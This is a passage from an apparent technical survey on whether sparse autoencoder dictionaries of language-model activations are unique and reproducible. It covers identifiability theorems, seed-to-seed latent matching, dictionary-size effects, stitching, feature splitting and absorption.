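A third gap is the encoder. The theorems allow any method of finding the codes, however slow, but an SAE has to compute them in one step. With the directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, the code with the smallest L1 norm for an activation $(a,b)$ with positive coordinates puts $\sqrt2\min(a,b)$ on $d_3$ and the remainder on $d_1$ or $d_2$. An active latent in an ordinary SAE is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. No single sum of this kind equals $\sqrt2\min(a,b)$ on both sides of the diagonal, so the encoder cannot find all of these codes even when the dictionary is exactly right. Nelson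 and colleagues saw a similar effect on synthetic data, where a slower search algorithm found much more consistent codes than the SAEs' own encoders, using the same dictionaries.

Latents in most SAEs cannot take negative values, which creates another obstacle. Researchers have found that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, apparently to make up for this. Two exactly opposite columns are linearly dependent, so a dictionary containing such a pair fails the spark condition even for $k=1$.

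### A fixed dictionary can leave the codes open

Nelson and colleagues prove that even if every training run returned the same dictionary, the codes could still differ. They construct a dictionary in which two separate pairs of columns span the same plane, so either pair can produce any point in it. The first pair lies along the axes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The second lies along $(1,\kappa)$ and $(\kappa,1)$, scaled to length one, for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the point $(1,1)$ is the sum of the first pair and also 0.745 times the sum of the second.

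Any continuous encoder for this dictionary that uses at most $k$ latents and keeps the error below some bound can be converted into two new encoders. The first codes each of the original's reconstructions again with the axis pair, and the second uses the other pair, while the remaining $k-2$ latents are the same in both. The reconstructions do not change, so neither does the error. If the reconstructions ever have a component in the shared plane, at least one of the new encoders activates different latents from the original on some input.

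The paper's abstract says this demonstrates theoretically that SAEs are highly unstable, but the theorem establishes less than that. It proves that a bad dictionary exists, and the one in the proof is extreme because all of its columns lie in a single $k$-dimensional subspace. It is an empirical question whether trained dictionaries contain such redundant pairs and whether training drifts between them. The theorem also compares only reconstruction error and the number of active latents, so an L1 penalty could still be lower for one pair. The theorem does establish that matching dictionaries are not enough for identifiability, so a test of it has to compare the codes as well.

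### Restricted isometry

To rule out bad dictionaries when there is some reconstruction error, the columns must be clearly independent and not just barely so. The classical way to express this is the restricted isometry property, which requires

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse $z$. A small $\delta$ means that $D$ nearly preserves the length of a sparse code, so two clearly different codes cannot produce almost the same activation. For two unit-length columns, $\delta$ is the absolute cosine of the angle between them: 0 for $d_1$ and $d_2$, and 0.71 for $d_1$ and $d_3$. All three together have $\delta = 1$, because some nonzero combination of them adds up to zero.

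Verifying the property requires checking every possible set of active latents. With 40 active out of 4,096, there are roughly $10^{96}$ sets. Nelson and colleagues therefore propose an approximate version covering only sets that occur in the data. They draw two inputs independently, combine their active latents into one set, and require the inequality to hold for all codes whose active latents belong to that set. One can estimate how well this version holds from a sample of inputs. The dictionary $d_1, d_2, d_3$ fails it if one input activates $d_1$ and $d_2$ and another activates $d_1$ and $d_3$.

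Their positive theorem compares two SAEs trained on the same data. The dictionaries and codes must nearly agree, up to order and sign, if both SAEs satisfy these assumptions:

1. The approximate condition holds with $\delta$ below 1.
2. For every latent, there are two inputs whose active sets share only that latent. For every pair of latents, there are two inputs with no active latents in common, one activating the first of the pair and the other activating the second.
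3. The reconstruction error stays below a fixed bound on every input.
4. Within each active set, the latent values vary freely enough to fill a region of positive volume in $k$ dimensions.
5. The activations have bounded length.
6. Given its active latents, each code uses the values that minimise the squared error.

The proof resembles the older ones. Each active set in the first SAE spans a subspace, and if the error is low, some active set in the second SAE must span nearly the same subspace. Two sets that share only latent $i$ correspond to two sets in the second SAE that also share exactly one latent, which is the match for $i$. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one concerns only agreement between runs and does not assume that a true dictionary exists.

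The fourth assumption replaces an earlier one about the variety of the codes, which was too weak to support the proof. Nelson and colleagues found the problem after the paper's acceptance, when they began to formalise the proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. They then repaired the argument.

The repaired theorem holds only at very low error. The error it permits is proportional to a constant that measures how varied the codes are, and the proof gives only a worst-case value for this constant. With $k=40$, the proof's formulas put the permitted error below $10^{-33}$ times the bound on activation length, for any $\delta$. The TopK SAE above had a typical error of 0.4. As with the sample count $T$, the true requirement may be far looser, but the theorem does not apply to any SAE with errors of this size. The theorem is useful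 in practice for the quantity it suggests measuring and for the training penalty that Nelson and colleagues derive from it.

### Recovery theorems from 2025

Two papers from 2025 study whether an SAE can recover the true features. Both assume that these features exist as a list of directions with sparse, non-negative values.

Cui and colleagues assume that the features are active independently of one another and that no two feature directions form an acute angle. Their SAE has no bias terms, and its encoder is the transpose of its decoder. They prove that it recovers the features in the limit of extreme sparsity, where nearly every activation contains at most one feature. They also state that the solution in this limit is unique if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. Outside this limit, recovery generally fails because of collisions like the one between 1.0 and 0.8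 above.

The uniqueness claim appears too strong as stated. The loss contains only the reconstruction error, which can be the same for a dictionary of ReLU latents and a rotated copy of it. For example, four features along $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ satisfy the condition on angles, and four latents along these directions reconstruct every point in the plane exactly. Four latents rotated by 45 degrees from these directions do too, so both dictionaries have zero loss, however sparse the features are. An L1 penalty or a TopK limit of one active latent would break this tie.

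In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) claim the first proof that a particular SAE training algorithm finds the true features, rather than a proof about the best possible solution. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts each latent's bias to keep it from being active too often or never. Their statistical model allows more features than dimensions and several active features per activation, so it is closer to superposition in practice than the extreme limit of Cui and colleagues. They acknowledge that such data do not have a unique factorisation in general, so they impose further conditions to make the features identifiable. The guarantee covers data drawn from this model. Their experiments on language models used an extended version of the algorithm, and nobody knows whether the activations of those models meet the conditions.

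### Features that fill a plane or a curve

All of these recovery theorems assign one direction to each feature, but some properties do not seem to fit this pattern. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B and found that activations for days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours lie near smooth curves or surfaces, which they call concept manifolds. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the related output tokens also changed gradually, so the position on the curve affects the model's output.

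A feature that fills a circle makes a dictionary ambiguous because the data determine the plane but not the axes within it, as with the activations spread evenly around a circle in the previous section. The theorem of Nelson and colleagues excludes this case because its second assumption requires inputs that activate one latent without the other, and on the circle both are active almost everywhere.

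An SAE can also cover a curve by having each latent respond to one stretch of it, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. Suppose that seven latents point at evenly spaced angles around a circle and only one is active at a time. The worst error is then $\sin(\pi/7) \approx 0.43$ of the radius, however the set of latents is rotated. If the data cluster around seven days, a tiling with one latent per day fits best, which leaves little freedom to rotate the set. Ages and temperatures have no such natural clusters, so their tilings are probably more arbitrary.

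Bhalla and colleagues looked for both patterns in practice. They trained SAEs of five designs on the Llama activations, with sparsity settings of 64, 128 or 256, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one by one and measured how well the group reconstructed it. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. The SAEs had therefore spread each manifold over many partly redundant latents rather than a compact group. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the final digit, and so were active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

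This finding may conflict with the fourth assumption of Nelson and colleagues, who regard it as pathological for an SAE to use $k$ latents where the data vary in fewer than $k$ ways. An SAE that spreads a one-dimensional curve over many overlapping latents does something close to this. The pathological case may therefore be less rare than they suppose, although other variation in the activations might fill the missing dimensions and remove the conflict.

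Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds help explain why SAEs differ between training runs, since several bases or tilings can describe the same curve equally well. The geometry makes this plausible, but their main experiments vary the design, size and sparsity of the SAEs without isolating the random seed, so they do not show how much of the disagreement between runs is due to manifolds.

They do show that a latent's direction is a poor guide to which manifold it belongs to. They took the three most relevant latents for each of colours, days and temperature, and tried to sort the nine into their groups. The cosine similarity of the decoder columns failed to separate the groups, while statistics on which latents were active together separated them clearly. Nine latents make a small test, but the circle example would predict this result, because two latents that span one plane can be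 perpendicular. For the same reason, two dictionaries can describe the same plane with pairs of directions up to 45 degrees apart, and a comparison of individual latents would count this as disagreement.

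## Dictionaries trained from different random seeds

The uniqueness theorems do not cover real SAEs, so researchers measure how much dictionaries differ. They train several SAEs on the same activations, changing only the seed, which sets the random starting weights. They measure what fraction of the latents in one dictionary have a counterpart in another. Published figures range from 30% to 93%, partly because the studies count counterparts differently.

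### Matching latents between two dictionaries

The order of latents is arbitrary, so any comparison of two dictionaries must first pair their latents, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder columns.

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in the first dictionary with the most similar latent in the second, even if several latents choose the same partner. One-to-one matching gives each latent a different partner and maximises the total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm does efficiently. Suppose that two latents, $a_1$ and $a_2$, have these similarities to the latents of a second dictionary:

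| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| $a_2$ | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Both $a_1$ and $a_2$ have $b_1$ as their nearest neighbour, with similarities of 0.95 and 0.80. One-to-one matching can use $b_1$ only once, so it chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$ gives $0.95 + 0.10 = 1.05$, while the reverse gives $0.20 + 0.80 = 1.00$, so $a_2$ is paired with $b_2$ at a similarity of only 0.10. If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, both latents have a match under nearest-neighbour matching, but only $a_1$ does under one-to-one matching.

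The choice between the two methods makes little difference in practice. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share of matches with either. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a 98% overlap between the sets of latents that the two methods matched.

The usual cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Unrelated directions almost never come this close in a space with hundreds of dimensions. But 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two latents the same, because at that angle about half of each latent's squared length is orthogonal to the other.

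Latents with similar decoder columns can also have different encoder directions, and so activate on different inputs. Paulo and Belrose therefore compute one matching from the decoders and another from the encoders. They count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this strict count along with two looser measures, the average nearest-neighbour cosine and the share of latents whose nearest-neighbour cosine is above 0.7. The three measures can give quite different scores for the same pair of dictionaries.

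### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Each run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Between the first two runs, 42% of latents met the strict criterion. Their lower figure of 30% comes from SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, making nine in total. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would still be unmatched after eight comparisons, so some latents must be much more reproducible than others. The unmatched share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. With only nine runs,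 it is uncertain where the share would level off.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured reproducibility for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, and was trained on a billion tokens. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder column whose cosine similarity to that latent's decoder column was at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs.

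They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The paper also reports 45% and 8% for TopK SAEs of the same size at the same layer, so details of the set-up can evidently shift these shares by several percentage points.

### What raises or lowers the overlap

Both research groups found that TopK dictionaries agree less when more latents are active at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs with 8,192 latents at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70M. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in both other runs. The share of stable latents was 64% at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$, and only 3.4% at $k=256$. Most latents in the $k=256$ dictionaries never fired, but even among those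 that did, only about 16% were stable. The direction of the effect agrees with the spark condition, which becomes stricter as $k$ grows.

The method of enforcing sparsity matters as well. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on GPT-2, including JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each latent:

| SAE design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
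|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about the same number of active latents, the ReLU SAE is much more stable than the TopK SAE but reconstructs the activations less well. Worse reconstruction does not seem to explain the whole difference, because the ReLU SAE with 91 active latents explains about as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32, yet only 0.6% of its latents are unstable, compared with 5.3% for the TopK SAE. One plausible reason is that an L1 penalty can favor one code over another that uses equally many latents, whereas a TopK limit cannot.

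Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with L1 training, but Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite ranking. On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs and a close variant were the most consistent of seven designs, ahead of the ordinary ReLU SAE. Song and colleagues attribute the ReLU SAE's low score to a large group of latents that rarely fired and matched poorly. They also chose each design's settings to maximise consistency, without holding sparsity equal. The ranking therefore probably depends on the training recipe, especially on how well it keeps latents active.

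Longer training increases the overlap, but the gains shrink. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell early and then levelled off near 8%. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, though more and more slowly.

The effect of dictionary size is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger dictionaries. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that increasing the dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 and increased it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. In Gemma-2 2B, the unstable share never exceeded 4.2% at any of the three layers and three sizes they tested. The large dictionary alone therefore can't explain the low overlap on Llama 3 8B.

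Very small dictionaries can agree well across seeds. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with 15 latents to sort the sentences a reasoning model writes into broad types of reasoning step. They trained five SAEs from different seeds on activations averaged over each sentence. On average, 14 of the 15 latents (93.3%) matched. An SAE with so few latents has to use them for the main directions of variation, which probably leaves little room for different seeds to produce different latents.

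These experiments mostly test sensitivity only to the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the data order fixed, and Lim and colleagues warn that this probably makes dictionaries easier to match. Shared starting weights can also produce misleading agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. They think this probably helped another group match latents between neighbouring layers in that collection.

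### Why the headline figures differ

Song and colleagues measure consistency with an average, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with $K$ latents each, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC}(D,D') = \frac{1}{K}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\cos\!\left(d_i,\,d'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings of the decoder columns. Their TopK SAEs scored about 0.80. This does not mean that 80% of latents matched. The score would be 0.80 if every pair had a cosine of 0.80, and also if four fifths of the pairs were identical and the rest perpendicular.

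Their results are closer to the second case. Of 16,383 pairs, 13,640 had a cosine above 0.58, so a count with the usual threshold of 0.7 would have matched at most 83% of latents. Because Song and colleagues selected the settings with the highest score, 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical result.

| Study | Activations | Latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP output | 32,768 | Share matched on encoder and decoder | 42% |
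| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | Share matched on encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Average share of other runs with a decoder match | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Average cosine of paired decoder columns | 0.80 |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 8,192 | Share with decoder matches in both other runs | 64% |
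| Venhoff and colleagues | Reasoning model, sentence averages | 15 | Share of pairs with cosine above 0.7 | 93% |

The two Pythia-160M results, 42% and 0.80, don't necessarily conflict, because they come from SAEs that differ in size, location in the network and how the settings were chosen. Only the measure behind the 42% requires the encoders to agree. A stricter threshold would lower most of these figures. Gerasimov and colleagues varied their threshold and found that a stricter one lowered the stable share and raised the unstable share for every design, but didn't change the ranking of the designs.

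### Which latents are unstable

Latents that fire often are usually more reproducible. In TopK SAEs trained by Song and colleagues, pairs in the rarest group had an average cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 in the most frequent group. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. But the relationship is loose, as Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched latents that fired more often than the average latent with a counterpart in every run.

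Lim and colleagues tested how well they could predict a latent's stability from a single training run. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, so 0.5 is chance. Firing frequency scored 0.61. The best single predictor, at 0.82, was neighbour crowding, a latent's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Six statistics together reached 0.87. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on Pythia-160M and somewhat less well on GPT-2, where they first had to rescale the statistics.

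The crowded latents were the more stable ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that every run should find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave more freedom. They ruled out two ways in which the result could be an artefact:

- Crowding might simply make close matches more likely by chance. When they rotated the other dictionary at random, which preserves its crowding but destroys any real correspondence, crowding no longer predicted which latents had the closest matches.
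- A crowded latent might match some neighbour of its true counterpart. But the activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90 across the evaluation text, while for the second-best match it was at most 0.03.

The match between crowded latents therefore looks real. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts that every run devotes capacity to, and that isolated latents may be accidents of the starting weights. They have not tested this explanation.

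Unstable latents also tend to respond to different inputs than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe the inputs that activate each latent. Among reasonably accurate descriptions, "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable latent responded to words beginning with "Tro", and a typical stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy using only the descriptions.

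To measure how much the latents matter, the same team set some of them to zero and put the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than offset the difference in firing frequency. Removing the unstable latents still barely affected the reconstruction and made next-token predictions only modestly worse, while removing the stable ones worsened both much more. This is good evidence that unstable latents matter less on average. It is weaker evidence about any single circuit, because an attribution graph describes one prompt, and a latent with a tiny average effect could still be important for that prompt.

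### Good explanations of latents that do not reappear

Many latents without a counterpart still have a clear meaning. In one Pythia SAE, Paulo and Belrose found a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given this description, a language model predicted with 86.5% accuracy whether the latent would activate on a text. The latent's assigned partner in another SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and an unrelated description. This example was chosen as an illustration, and latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average. But the descriptions of a substantial fraction of latents found in only one SAE also scored high, so Paulo and Belrose conclude that any single run is likely to miss a number of interpretable features.

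A control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues makes it less clear what we can infer about the network from those latents. They trained SAEs in the same way on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and many of the resulting latents still had accurate descriptions. This can happen because even a random network passes along information about its input tokens, and text contains many patterns that are easy to describe. An accurate description shows that a latent responds to a recognisable pattern, but not that the network learned the pattern or uses it.

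Stability did separate the two networks. Over a wide range of thresholds, a large share of latents was stable for the trained GPT-2, while the stable share collapsed for the random one. Both sets of SAEs used the same training procedure, with a shared data order, so these conditions alone do not produce the trained network's high agreement.

### Local optima, arbitrary bases or noise

Disagreement between runs could mean that training got stuck in poor solutions, though the optimiser can find a unique answer at least in easy cases. Song and colleagues generated artificial data from 16 known features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time, and trained TopK SAEs with 16 latents. The learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true ones.

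For real activations, the plateau near 8% shows that too little training is not the whole problem. Runs could still be stuck in poor local optima that more training would not help them leave. The clearest sign of this would be a dictionary that reconstructs much better than the usual ones at the same sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries from the most reproducible latents of several runs, and these reconstructed about as well as ordinary ones. This indirect evidence makes many nearly equivalent solutions seem more likely than a single good one that most runs miss.

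Unstable latents might instead be noise, which fits their small effect on reconstruction but does not fit their geometry well. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder columns in one run, and it worked almost as well on other runs. The individual directions changed from run to run, but they came from a recognisable region of activation space.

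Gerasimov and colleagues conclude from this and related measurements that each run learns a different basis for largely the same subspace. They estimated how many dimensions the unstable decoder columns fill using effective rank, which is lower when a few directions account for most of the variation. The effective rank of these columns was 59–65% of the full 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable latents. The main directions of the unstable set in one run also accurately described the unstable sets of other runs.

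The subspace is "low-rank" only by comparison, with about 450 to 500 dimensions. A random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of the squared length of unrelated vectors, so some overlap is expected by chance. The classifier is stronger evidence because it must distinguish unstable latents from other latents in the same dictionary.

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested the mechanism on artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had generic directions, and another 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. The SAEs recovered the 80 generic features in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Theory predicts poor reproducibility for these 20, because 20 directions in one plane cannot meet the spark condition.

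But rotation within the plane cannot fully explain this result. If only four latents are evenly spaced around a plane, every direction in it is within 45 degrees of one of them, which is close enough to count as a match. The SAEs must therefore have covered the plane poorly, or many of their latents must have pointed partly out of it. In a subspace with hundreds of dimensions, however, two sets of latents can span the whole subspace without a single match.

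Lim and colleagues argue against the subspace account. They find that matched latents in crowded regions fire on the same tokens, and conclude that these latents are not arbitrary members of a shared subspace. But their evidence is about latents that reappear across seeds, while Gerasimov and colleagues use the account to explain latents that don't, so both findings can be true.

Alternatively, each run may learn a different subset of a larger set of real features. Song and colleagues set up this case with 800 true features and only 80 latents. The learned directions had an average cosine of 0.75 with their true counterparts and 0.60 with those of another run. Runs can also disagree when there are too many latents. With 160 latents for 80 features, the best 80 latents had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true features, but the average between runs, which included the surplus latents, was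 only 0.77. So two dictionaries can look rather different even though both contain nearly all the true features.

The evidence suggests that at least some unstable latents result from an arbitrary choice of basis, but nobody knows how many. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they demonstrated one possible mechanism and did not show that it produces every unstable latent in a real model. They also note that which latents count as stable or unstable depends on the thresholds they chose.

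### Whether to demand consistency

Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat an SAE as a useful way to decompose activations rather than a complete list of the features a network uses. On this view, a latent can help predict or steer a model even if another training run would not produce it.

Song and colleagues reply that researchers should demand consistency and report it routinely, preferably broken down by firing frequency. If dictionaries change from run to run, researchers have to label the latents again each time, and others can't easily replicate their circuits. They accept that exploratory work can use a single run, but want claims about causes or safety to be supported by a quantified level of stability. They also argue that circuits are hard to validate when the features they are built from change between runs, in response to the objection that higher-level circuits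 matter more than individual features.

Their score of 0.80 shows that consistency can be fairly high, but it hardly refutes Paulo and Belrose. At least 17% of the pairs in their best TopK SAEs fell below the usual threshold, and agreement was worst for rare latents. A safety check may depend on these rare latents, because the behaviour it is meant to detect may also be rare.

A method can also be consistent without finding useful features. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, returns the same components every time as long as their variances differ, but few researchers would take these components for a network's features. A very small dictionary may be consistent because it leaves out most of the detail. A consistency score is therefore informative only together with reconstruction quality, sparsity and dictionary size.

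How much consistency a researcher needs depends on the claim. If switching off a latent changes the model's output, that effect is real whether or not another run would produce the same latent. A claim that the network lacks a feature is less reliable, because about a third of the latents in each Pythia dictionary were absent from all eight others.

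## Dictionaries of different sizes

The number of latents in an SAE, which a researcher chooses before training, affects which features it finds, even when the seed makes little difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared SAEs with 3,072 latents trained on GPT-2 from different seeds, and found that 94% of the latents in one matched a latent in another, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their decoder columns. SAEs of different sizes differed much more.

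Dictionary size would matter little if a larger dictionary contained the smaller one plus extra entries, because researchers could keep enlarging the dictionary until there was nothing left to add. Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries work this way. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

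### Stitching

Each latent contributes separately to an SAE's output, so researchers can move it to another SAE along with its encoder row, bias and decoder column. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. If adding a latent from a larger SAE improves a smaller SAE's reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing some information. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE probably represented that information already, and the combined SAE includes it twice.

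They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2, doubling the size each time from 768 to 98,304 latents. They trained each SAE on 300 million tokens of web text with the same L1 penalty weight. On average, between 35 and 44 latents were active per token.

Because testing every combination of latents would take too long, they sorted latents by cosine similarity. A latent in the larger SAE is "novel" if its similarity to every decoder column in the smaller SAE is below 0.7, and otherwise it is a "reconstruction" latent. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier blog post, report what happened when they added each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one:

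| Effect of adding the latent | Novel latents | Reconstruction latents |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls | 628 | 281 |
| Error rises | 29 | 598 |
| Total | 657 (43%) | 879 (57%) |

The post's summary gives rougher shares of 35% and 65%. One novel latent responds to "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE responds to words like "suggest" and "note", and the two latents have a cosine similarity of only 0.35. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

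The threshold identifies novel latents well, since 96% of them reduced the error, but 32% of the reconstruction latents did too. Bussmann and Leask call the threshold of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, and the later paper used 0.4 for two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, so the exact shares of novel and reconstruction latents mean little.

The novel latents are good evidence that the smaller dictionary is incomplete, but they do not show that the larger one is complete. They would also be compatible with simple nesting, in which the larger dictionary keeps the 768 old latents and adds 768 new ones. The reconstruction latents rule this out. All 879 have a close counterpart among only 768 latents, so some must share one. Some are also close to several latents in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues therefore had to swap whole groups of linked latents to exchange equivalent parts of two dictionaries.

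### How much of a small dictionary recurs

One can also ask how many of the smaller dictionary's latents reappear in the larger one. Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, did this for a six-layer transformer trained on molecules written as strings of characters. They trained ReLU SAEs of three sizes on each layer and counted a latent as recovered if its best match in the larger SAE had a cosine similarity above 0.9:

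| Layer | 2,048 to 4,096 latents | 4,096 to 8,192 latents | 2,048 to 8,192 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 23% | 47% |
| 1 | 79% | 82% | 72% |
| 2 | 68% | 74% | 49% |
| 3 | 58% | 65% | 38% |
| 4 | 45% | 61% | 27% |
| 5 | 35% | 53% | 27% |

Varadi and colleagues emphasise the recovery of over 80% at layer 1 and report 55–65% for the deeper layers. Both figures come from comparing the two larger dictionaries. When the dictionaries differ fourfold in size, recovery falls to 27–38% in layers 3 to 5. Layer 0 has some of the lowest values in the table, so the high figure at layer 1 does not apply to early layers in general.

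Still, 0.9 is a strict threshold, far above what unrelated directions would reach by chance. At layer 1, most of the smaller dictionary seems to survive. Varadi and colleagues suggest this may be because the model has a fairly fixed set of basic chemical features there. But they did not compare SAEs of equal size from different seeds, so it is unclear how much of the loss in other layers is due to size.

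### Feature splitting

Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a smaller dictionary becomes several more specific latents in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that respond to the first letter of a word. In one SAE on Gemma 2 2B, they found separate latents for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and tokens starting with uppercase "L", though a single "starts with L" latent would also have made sense.

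A small calculation shows why training rewards this. Let $p$ be a direction of length one for "starts with L", and let $q$ be a perpendicular direction of length one for the letter's case. Suppose the activation is $p + \tfrac12 q$ for an uppercase "L" and $p - \tfrac12 q$ for a lowercase one. A single latent along $p$ leaves a squared error of 0.25 on every such word. There are two ways to remove this error:

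- Keep $p$ and add latents along $q$ and $-q$. Each word then needs two active latents, with an L1 penalty of 1.5.
- Replace $p$ with one latent along $p + \tfrac12 q$ and another along $p - \tfrac12 q$. Each word then needs only one active latent, with a penalty of 1.12.

The second option is sparser and uses fewer latents, but the general latent disappears. Both new latents have a cosine similarity of 0.89 with $p$, so stitching would classify them as reconstruction latents.

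Training for sparsity also favours latents that combine unrelated features. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, uses two active latents to describe a coloured shape, while an SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one. A large SAE may therefore learn a "blue square" latent even if the network represents "blue" and "square" separately.

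Splitting is not necessarily harmful. Chanin and colleagues point out that both "L" latents are easy to recognise, and which version is more useful depends on the question.

### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent appears to stand for a property but doesn't activate on some inputs that have it, because a more specific latent's direction already includes the general latent's direction. For example, a "starts with L" latent might not activate on "lion".

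Let $p$ again stand for "starts with L", and let $c$ be a perpendicular direction for the word "lion". Ignoring case, other words starting with "L" have the activation $p$, and "lion" has $p + c$. The obvious dictionary contains $p$ and $c$, so "lion" needs two active latents and has an L1 penalty of 2. If we replace $c$ with a latent along $(p+c)/\sqrt2$, that latent alone reconstructs "lion" exactly, with a penalty of 1.41, and the code for the other words stays the same.

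The general latent still writes $p$, but it must now not activate on "lion". It can do this by reading the direction $p - c$, which gives 1 for other "L" words and 0 for "lion". Reconstruction is no worse because "lion" always starts with "L". Absorption is therefore a risk whenever one feature implies another.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature, even though it had enough latents to represent each feature separately.

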